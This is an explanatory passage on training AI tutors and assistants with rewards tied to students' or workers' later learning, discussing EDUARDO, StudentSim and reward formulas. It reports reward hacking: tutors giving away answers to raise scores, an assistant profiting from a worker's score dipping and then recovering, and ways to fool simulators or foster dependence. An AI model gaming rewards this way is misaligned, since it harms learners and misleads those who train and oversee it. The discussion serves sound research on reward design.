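Some rewards are based only on the student's next answer. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) trains a tutor to prefer replies that follow good teaching principles and that a model of students predicts will lead to a correct next answer. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) tests a simulated student at the end of the conversation, on the problem just discussed. The student can still see the tutor's words, so the tutor can raise the score by stating the answer, and the researchers had to add a penalty for doing so. They note that measuring real learning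 would require a delayed test on new problems.

In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) designed a harder test for a tutor called EDUARDO. The student is Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that makes real mistakes in mathematics. The student first attempts a problem 16 times without help, then discusses a similar problem with the tutor for up to 22 turns. Afterwards, the researchers replace everything the tutor said with a placeholder and give the student 16 more attempts at the first problem, so it can use only what it wrote itself during the conversation.

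If the student's success rate rises from p₀ to p₁, the gain is

gain = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ (1 − p₀)

If a student's success rate rises from 40% to 55%, the gain is 0.25, because the student has closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. If the rate falls, the researchers use the plain difference, p₁ − p₀. The tutor gets a fixed penalty if another model judges that it said something false or gave away the solution.

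The penalty was essential for reducing how often the tutor gave away the solution. Without it, a small version of the tutor did so in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% with it. Yet the student's gain was almost the same, at 0.23 and 0.25. Hiding the tutor's words removed the benefit of giving the answer but did not discourage it.

Training the largest version raised the student's gain from 0.22 to 0.29. In recorded lessons between human teachers and simulated pupils, an automatic grader preferred the model's next reply to the teacher's 89% of the time, up from 82% before training. The model also asked students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often, although it was not explicitly rewarded for doing so.

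EDUARDO completely stopped asking students to work independently. Good tutors withdraw their help as a student improves, and the benefits appear over many problems. EDUARDO's reward covered only one problem, so training never rewarded independent work. A workplace assistant whose reward ended with each conversation could also stop encouraging people to work independently.

The student in this experiment also does not learn in the ordinary sense. Its underlying model never changes, and it improves only because useful notes remain in its prompt. It cannot forget those notes over a month or get bored, and Macina and colleagues acknowledge that it lacks human memory limits and emotions. They did not test the tutor on people.

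Training AI tutors with more realistic simulated students might help. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built simulators of 60 real learners of chess, English and mathematics. They trained a general simulator on many people's records, then adjusted a copy for each learner using that learner's records. The chess simulators predicted a player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 imitating the player. Expert raters preferred a chess tutor trained with one of these simulators over one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student.

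The simulators still do not show how much a person would learn. Yang and colleagues tested how the simulators respond to teaching by checking whether they gave the correct answer after a tutor's explanation. A simulator that always accepts the correction gets a perfect score on this test, even if the real learner would have stayed confused or forgotten the answer by the next day.

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of AI tutors, describes a five-month high-school trial that combined an AI tutor with a system for choosing practice problems. The system used signals from pupils' interactions to adjust the difficulty of the problems. Pupils who used it did better in an unassisted final exam than pupils who got the problems in a fixed order. The system was not trained on the exam results, but the trial shows that using early signals to adjust practice can sometimes improve results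 months later.

All of this work concerns learners. Macina and colleagues suggest that the same reward could suit any assistant meant to build its user's abilities, but none of these projects trained a workplace assistant on how well workers later performed without it. A company that wanted to try this would have to test its staff regularly and decide which skills they still need.

### How the approaches compare

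| Approach | Wait for the late result | Personal data | An easy way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating after a simulated outcome | none | little or none | write work that misleads the simulator |
| Predicting from early signs | 60 days at Spotify, though learning starts sooner | each user's later behaviour | make users dependent on the tool |
| Extending code in stages | minutes to hours | none | prepare only for the requests used in training |
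| Testing the user alone | none with simulated students, months with real workers | test results linked to conversations | teach only what the test covers |

A large company could overcome much of the noise in real results that arrive late. Suppose one version of an assistant leads to serious errors in 4% of reports and another in 3%. The company would need about 5,300 reports from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An assistant with millions of users can produce that many in a day, but the company also has to find out which reports contained serious errors, and its customers may never tell it.

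Crediting a single answer is much harder. A worker who asks 20 questions a day for 60 working days gets 1,200 answers before taking a test. If good answers raise the score by 0.2 SD in total, each contributes less than 0.0002 SD on average. Chakrabarti and Indurthi's method would not solve this, because it requires a record of every action that led to the result, and nobody records everything a worker does for three months.

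The company could instead randomly assign each worker one style of help for the whole period and compare the styles. This works best if one person's result does not depend on the help others receive, as Zhang and colleagues assume for podcast listeners. That assumption fails for code, because a bug that one programmer accepts may take up a colleague's time. The company would then have to assign styles to whole teams, which would leave fewer independent results to compare.

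Simulations reduce the need to follow people over time, but personalised ones create their own privacy problem. A model that reproduces an employee's typical mistakes is also a detailed record of their weaknesses, which a manager might want to use in decisions about pay or promotion.

A developer can check a simulator against past trials. If simulated pupils with an ordinary chatbot do better in both practice and the exam, unlike the real pupils in the Turkish maths trial, the developer should not use them to train a tutor. A simulator that passes this check could still be wrong about a new subject or a new kind of tutor. According to the review of AI tutors, frequent early rewards are generally easier to learn from but also easier to exploit, while later ones are closer to real learning but noisier and more dependent on simulators.

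A late measure can also allow reward hacking. Suppose a company tests its staff every quarter and rewards the assistant using EDUARDO's formula. If a worker's success rate falls from 60% to 50%, the assistant loses 0.1. If the rate returns to 60% the next quarter, the assistant gains 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. It ends up 0.1 ahead although the worker has learned nothing. This cannot happen in EDUARDO, because the researchers measure the student's starting level before any conversation and the student never changes. A company could avoid this problem by always comparing workers with a randomly chosen group that uses a different version of the assistant.

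Many users want the work done quickly, and even a perfect measure of learning wouldn't change that. A programmer with a deadline may switch to another assistant if the first keeps asking questions, and the first assistant's developer would then lose both the customer and the later test result.

A combined reward makes the choice explicit. Suppose direct answers give a score of 0.9 for the work and 0.4 for what the user can do alone later, while guidance gives 0.6 for both. If w is the weight on later skill, direct answers earn

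0.9 × (1 − w) + 0.4 × w = 0.9 − 0.5w

and guidance earns 0.6 whatever the weight. Training therefore favours guidance only if w is above 0.6. That might suit a trainee lawyer who will one day have to check other people's drafts, but it makes little sense for someone who needs a single spreadsheet formula. The user, the employer and the client who pays for later errors may each want a different weight, and the assistant's developer usually hears only from the user.
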